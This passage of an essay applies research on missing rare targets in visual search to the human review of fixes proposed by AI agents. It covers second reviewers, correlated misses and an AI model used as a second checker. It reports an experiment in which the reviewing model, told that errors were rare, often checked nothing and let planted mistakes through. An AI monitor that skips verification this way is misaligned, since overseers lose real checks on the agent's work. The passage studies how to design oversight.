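For an approver, the equivalent of the eye tracker would be a panel listing the logs they have not opened. These results give little reason to expect much from it, since an approver who has seen a hundred good rollbacks would still expect to find nothing important in an unread log. A prompt that named one specific check, such as comparing the time of the first failure with the time of the release, might do better, because the deciding fact could be in only a few places in a proposal. Nobody has tested the panel or the prompt.

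### Asking for the weakest point

One change in instructions removed the low-prevalence effect, at least in the laboratory. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues stopped asking people whether a target was present and instead had them pick out the item on every display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people who got the usual instructions showed a strong low-prevalence effect, but the researchers could not detect one in people who got the new instructions.

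The method never lets people answer "no", so they can't get into the habit of doing so. But it also produces a suspect on every display, and nearly all the suspects are harmless when targets are rare. An airport using it would have to open every bag, unless someone then decided which suspects were real targets.

In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva tested the effect of adding a yes-or-no judgment after people locate a possible target. People searched for a T among shapes that were nearly Ts, clicked on the most T-like one, and in one condition also said whether it was a true T. The low-prevalence effect returned in the yes-or-no answers, where people were less likely to accept a real T when real ones were rare. In a similar test with videos of road traffic, people clicked on the most hazardous place in the scene and then said whether a driver would need to respond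 to it. They located the hazards equally well at either prevalence, but still showed the effect when they judged whether a response was necessary.

In terms of the two-threshold model, the new instructions seem to deal with quitting too early and leave the strict decision criterion untouched.

An approver could do something similar by naming the weakest point of every proposed fix before accepting or rejecting it. For the online shop, a good answer would be that the failures may have started before release 214. The experiments suggest that this would help approvers find the problem, but that some would then decide it wasn't serious enough to justify rejecting the fix.

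How much the question helps therefore depends on whether approvers miss most wrong fixes because they don't see the evidence or because they see it and approve the fix anyway. Suppose an approver sees the evidence against a wrong fix 40% of the time and, when they see it, rejects the fix 75% of the time. They miss 70% of wrong fixes. If naming a weakest point doubled the first figure to 80% and left the second unchanged, they would miss 40%. The experiment with the AI coding agent suggests that not seeing the evidence is the bigger problem, since it accounted for most of the programmers' failures.

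The second step also matters less when the evidence is decisive. The near-T shapes were hard to tell from real Ts, so a shift in criterion could change the answer. An approver who has seen a failed wait at 02:06 and a release at 02:10 has a clearer choice. Letting a program check the evidence where it can may also help. For example, the approver writes that the failures may have begun before the release, the program compares the two times, and the decision depends on the result.

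There are two reasons for doubt. First, all the letters were in plain view, whereas an approver who reads only the proposal will name a weak point in it, and the deciding fact may be elsewhere. Second, the answers may become a formality. If an agent is wrong once in a hundred proposals, 99 of every 100 weak points will be harmless, and an approver may soon type the same phrase each time. If the question takes a minute, it adds about 17 hours of work per 1,000 proposals. In the example above it would stop three more wrong fixes, which is a reasonable use of time for serious mistakes, but only if approvers keep answering it properly.

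### Choosing who reviews

If it's hard to make people better at finding rare targets, an employer could look for people who are already good at it. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students do a difficult search for a T among 24 letters. The students found 58% of the Ts when half of the displays contained one and 40% when a tenth of them did.

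Students' accuracy at 10% prevalence varied widely, with a standard deviation that works out to about 21 percentage points. Each student saw only 27 Ts in that condition, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about nine points, so most of the variation reflects real differences between students.

Five measures together accounted for 52% of that variation:

- accuracy in the same search at 50% prevalence
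- memory for the colours and positions of a few squares
- vigilance, tested by having students watch a stream of letters and press a key when an X followed an A
- speed in shifting attention to an unexpected place
- introversion, from a short questionnaire

The whole set took about an hour. Students who did well on the first two measures also raised fewer false alarms, so they were not just more willing to report a T. The better searchers took longer to answer "no", which suggests that they kept looking when others gave up.

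The first measure, how well people spotted common Ts, was the best predictor of how well they spotted rare ones. Its correlation with accuracy at 10% prevalence was 0.67, which accounts for about 45% of the variation, and the other four measures added only a few percentage points. Predicting from common targets is useful because such a test is quick, while one at the prevalence of breast screening would take thousands of images.

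Peltier and Becker recommend such tests to employers, but they tested only students, on one kind of target, at a prevalence no lower than 10%. They also note that training might outweigh these differences in experts.

For approvers, the closest counterpart would be a set of recorded incidents in which half of the proposals are wrong. Forty incidents at five minutes each would take a little over three hours. The score could help a team rank its engineers, though it would understate how many wrong fixes each would miss in real work, where wrong fixes are rarer. Most teams share on-call duty among everyone, so they can't use a ranking to decide who answers the phone at 02:10, but they could use it to decide whom to ask for a second opinion.

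### Two people on the same case

Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, tested the effect of a second opinion. They taught 48 people without medical training to recognise a tumour in mammograms. Working alone, each person judged 1,000 images, 20 of which contained a cancer. Each also judged another 1,000 in a pair. Half of the pairs sat together at one screen and had to agree on an answer. The other pairs worked in separate rooms, and the experimenters counted a cancer as found if either person reported it. Everyone also did a shorter task at 50% prevalence and could correct their previous answer.

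People working alone missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Pairs who sat together showed no significant low-prevalence effect. Pairs in separate rooms had about 240 chances to miss a cancer, and at least one person caught it every time. The false alarm rate was about 1% overall and did not differ significantly between pairs and individuals.

Sitting together seemed to make people more sensitive, though the evidence was weak. When they worked in separate rooms, one "yes" was enough to make the combined answer "yes", so that answer was less conservative than either person's alone.

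The perfect score was partly due to an easy target. People had only one tumour to learn, and the researchers placed it where anyone who looked at it could recognise it. In a second experiment, people looked for eight different masses and raised more false alarms. The researchers also had some pairs read the images in opposite orders, so that one reader would be fresh for the cases the other saw when tired. The order made no difference, and a clinical trial had found the same.

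The pairs that Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2007, who searched luggage for weapons, did much worse. Kunar and colleagues describe the improvement from pairing as small and point out that those pairs could not correct accidental responses. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Weijia Chen and Piers Howe offer a different explanation, that the two searchers tended to miss the same weapons. Overlapping objects in a suitcase can hide a weapon from everyone, whereas anyone who looked at the tumour in the breast screening task could see it.

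### When both reviewers miss the same thing

Two reviewers help only if they miss different targets. *Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Li, Hulleman and colleagues) distinguishes stochastic misses, which happen by chance and might not recur on a second look, from deterministic misses, which the same person will repeat.

Researchers can measure how many misses are due to chance by showing the same display twice. If all of them are, the share of targets missed both times is the square of the share missed in a single showing. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched displays of 24 letters, twice each. When a display contained two clear Ts, people missed a T both times on 4.8% of the displays, about what chance would produce. When one of the two Ts was faint, the figure was 17.8%. Two different people would probably have fewer misses in common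 than one person looking twice, but a faint T would be harder for both of them to see.

The effect on a pair of approvers follows from one formula. If each misses a share m of wrong fixes, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 proposed fixes are wrong, and an approver with a 30% miss rate lets three of them through. The table shows what happens when a second approver also reads every proposal, spending five minutes on each, and either approver can reject a proposal.

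| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Escaped wrong fixes | Second approver's reading per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.9 | 40 hours |
| 0.25 | 14% | 1.4 | 53 hours |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.0 | 79 hours |
| 0.75 | 25% | 2.5 | 159 hours |
| 1 | 30% | 3.0 | No extra catches |

Approvers' misses can be highly correlated even if they don't copy each other. Suppose a quarter of the wrong fixes look exactly like sound ones on the approval screen, so everybody accepts them, and each approver independently misses 6.7% of the rest. Each approver then misses 30% overall. Two approvers together miss 25.3%, and a third would lower that only to about 25%. The correlation between two approvers' misses is 0.78. To catch the wrong fixes that look sound, someone has to see different evidence, such as the time of the first failure.

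Adding a second approver who misses different things helps more than having a single approver try to be stricter. At a d′ of 2, an approver who misses 30% of wrong fixes rejects about 69 of the 990 sound ones. Two such approvers, working independently and each able to reject a fix, reject about 134 sound ones. The second approver therefore adds about 31 rejections of sound fixes for each extra wrong fix stopped, compared with 53 when the single approver in the earlier calculation went from missing 30% to missing 20%.

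In breast screening, a second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist read 99,013 mammograms without knowing the first one's verdict. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancers being found. The second reader's led to another 82, along with 530 more false alarms, or between six and seven for every extra cancer. In a smaller programme of 28,636 women, described in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, which raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) from 87.8% to 94.8%.

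Such records can't show how many cancers both readers missed until those cancers are found later, as many are. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* uses data from 729 women with cancer, each of whom had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had passed as normal. Specialists reviewed those images and sorted the cancers into those the radiologists had overlooked, those that showed only slight signs, and those nobody could reasonably have seen. A second reader can help with the first group and perhaps a little with the second, but not with the third.

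### A second reader or more targets

Becker and colleagues warn that double reading may be too expensive, and the hours in the table support this. Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent on known targets. They compared two procedures that used the same number of readings. In the first, based on breast screening in Victoria, Australia, two people judged every display and a third settled disagreements. In the second, one person judged each display, and the time saved went to many extra displays that all contained a target. These catch trials raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The observers knew about them and got feedback only on them, and other people reviewed whatever the observers reported.

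When the targets were letters, the catch trials probably led people to find more of them but also to raise more false alarms, and there was only weak evidence that sensitivity improved. The two workloads were also not quite equal. People in the catch-trial condition took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that a display was empty, compared with 13.5 seconds for the pairs.

The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. With catch trials, people again found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth testing in a clinical trial. With only seven pairs in each experiment, they could have missed a small advantage for either method.

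This suggests that planting wrong fixes and adding a second approver help in different ways. Planted cases mostly make an approver more willing to reject, so they suit work in which wrong fixes are easy to recognise once someone looks. A second approver can add sensitivity, but only to the extent that they notice something the first did not.

One option is to divide the work between reviewers. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe research by Menneer and colleagues in which people who split the target types among themselves missed fewer rare targets than people who searched for every type. Searching for two types at once lowers accuracy when the types look different from each other, and the drop can be larger when targets are rare.

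One approver could check whether the stated cause fits the timing of the failures, while another checks what the change would do to the data. At the online shop, the first would find the failed wait at 02:06 and the second would find that release 213 cannot write the new format. But only one person would then be looking for each kind of mistake. If two approvers both check everything, each misses 30% of mistakes, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 20% of mistakes get past both. Dividing the work would catch more only if each specialist missed less than 20% of the mistakes they were looking for. It would also halve the reading, which may be the better reason to do it.

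### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. This approval was separate from Amazon's existing code review and added a second reviewer. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" that affected large parts of the system and linked them to changes made with generative AI.

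The Decoder gives no figures on outages before or after the rule. Even if outages fell, it would be hard to credit the senior engineers, because companies usually adopt such a rule after an unusually bad period, and the next period is likely to be better anyway.

Senior engineers probably recognise more defects, as the advanced programmers did in the experiment with the AI coding agent. But the search experiments suggest that a senior engineer who reviews second may miss a larger share of the wrong changes, because they are rarer once the first reviewer has removed most of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are wrong and the first reviewer misses 16 of them, the rate in the 2005 experiment at 10% prevalence. The senior engineer then sees 16 wrong changes among 916, a prevalence of under 2%. At that prevalence people missed closer to 30% of targets than 16%, so four or five of the 16 might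 get through instead of two or three. The 16 are also likely to be harder to spot, because the first reviewer has already caught the more obvious mistakes.

The senior engineer also knows that a colleague was satisfied with the change, and may look less carefully as a result. The radiologists in the large screening study avoided both problems because each read every image without knowing the other's verdict.

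A code change can usually wait until morning for a senior engineer to review it, but delaying the fix for a failing service prolongs the outage. If it takes ten minutes to wake a second approver and explain the incident, doing so for 1,000 proposed fixes adds 167 hours of outage. If ten of those fixes are wrong and the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second approver would stop about one of them. A team would therefore want to reserve a second approver for changes that are hard to undo, such as those that alter stored data, and let one person approve a restart.

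### An AI system as the second reviewer

A program can read a proposal immediately, at any hour, which removes most of that delay. In breast screening, software has done almost as well as a second person. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a trial from 2006 and 2007 in which 28,204 women had their mammograms read both ways. One reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The reader with software recalled more women for further tests (3.9% against 3.4%). All the readers were experienced, and the software marked scanned film images, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems.

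A language model that checks another model's work might also miss a larger share of mistakes when they are rare, though for different reasons than a person would. Unless its designers give it a memory, it starts each review without having seen a long run of good proposals. But it can read in its instructions that the agent is nearly always right.

Lijo varied that statement in the October 2026 experiment with business briefs. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed mistake as ten hours. With those values, a full check saves time on average only when more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong.

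The model followed that arithmetic closely. When Lijo told it truthfully that 2% of briefs were wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every line in every review. It almost never did a partial check, although a single lookup caught about a third of the mistakes Lijo had planted.

A low stated error rate made the model check less, but the experiment did not measure how many mistakes it missed when mistakes were actually rare, because none of the briefs in the 2% condition contained a mistake and only one did in the 5% condition. If the model checks nothing in three out of four reviews when the stated error rate is low, it should miss about three-quarters of the wrong briefs. It missed none at 10% or above, so the share of mistakes it caught would fall more steeply than in any of the human experiments.

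Given the prices in its instructions, the model was right to skip those checks. Skipping them is dangerous when the stated error rate is wrong or out of date. Lijo told the model that 3% of briefs were wrong when the true rate was 30%, and in that condition he also tested an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified. The instruction hardly helped: a wrong figure got through in 17.5% of briefs with it and 22.5% without it. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

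The model missed 16 mistakes in this part of the experiment, and in every case it had not looked at any line that would have exposed the mistake. Whenever it did look at such a line, it corrected the mistake. People, by contrast, sometimes look straight at a rare target and dismiss it.

That makes the remedy simpler than it is for people. When Lijo told the model nothing about the error rate, it checked every line of all 20 drafts. He also cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored the reviewer's performance, but warning the reviewer did not. A team that uses a second model to check fixes should therefore leave the agent's track record out of the second model's instructions and require certain checks every time, whatever the model expects to find. For a proposed rollback, one required check would be when the first failure occurred.

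Thorough checking takes time and money. In Lijo's test, having a stronger model review a cheap model's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as using the stronger model alone and took 3.2 times as long. The review corrected nothing, because the cheap model had made no mistakes. By his rule, a team needs about 3/q cases in a row without a mistake before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below q. At a threshold of 1%, the team would need about 300 clean cases before dropping the check on a class of fixes, which would take 30 weeks at ten proposals a week.

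The experiment also doesn't show how often two models miss the same errors. Lijo planted the mistakes himself, whereas a real wrong fix would be one that a language model had proposed. If both models attribute a failure to a release just because it came after the release, the second will approve the bad rollback at the online shop for the same reason that the first proposed it. A team can test for this by giving the second model wrong fixes that the team's agent proposed in past incidents, along with the logs but not the agent's explanations, and counting how many it rejects.
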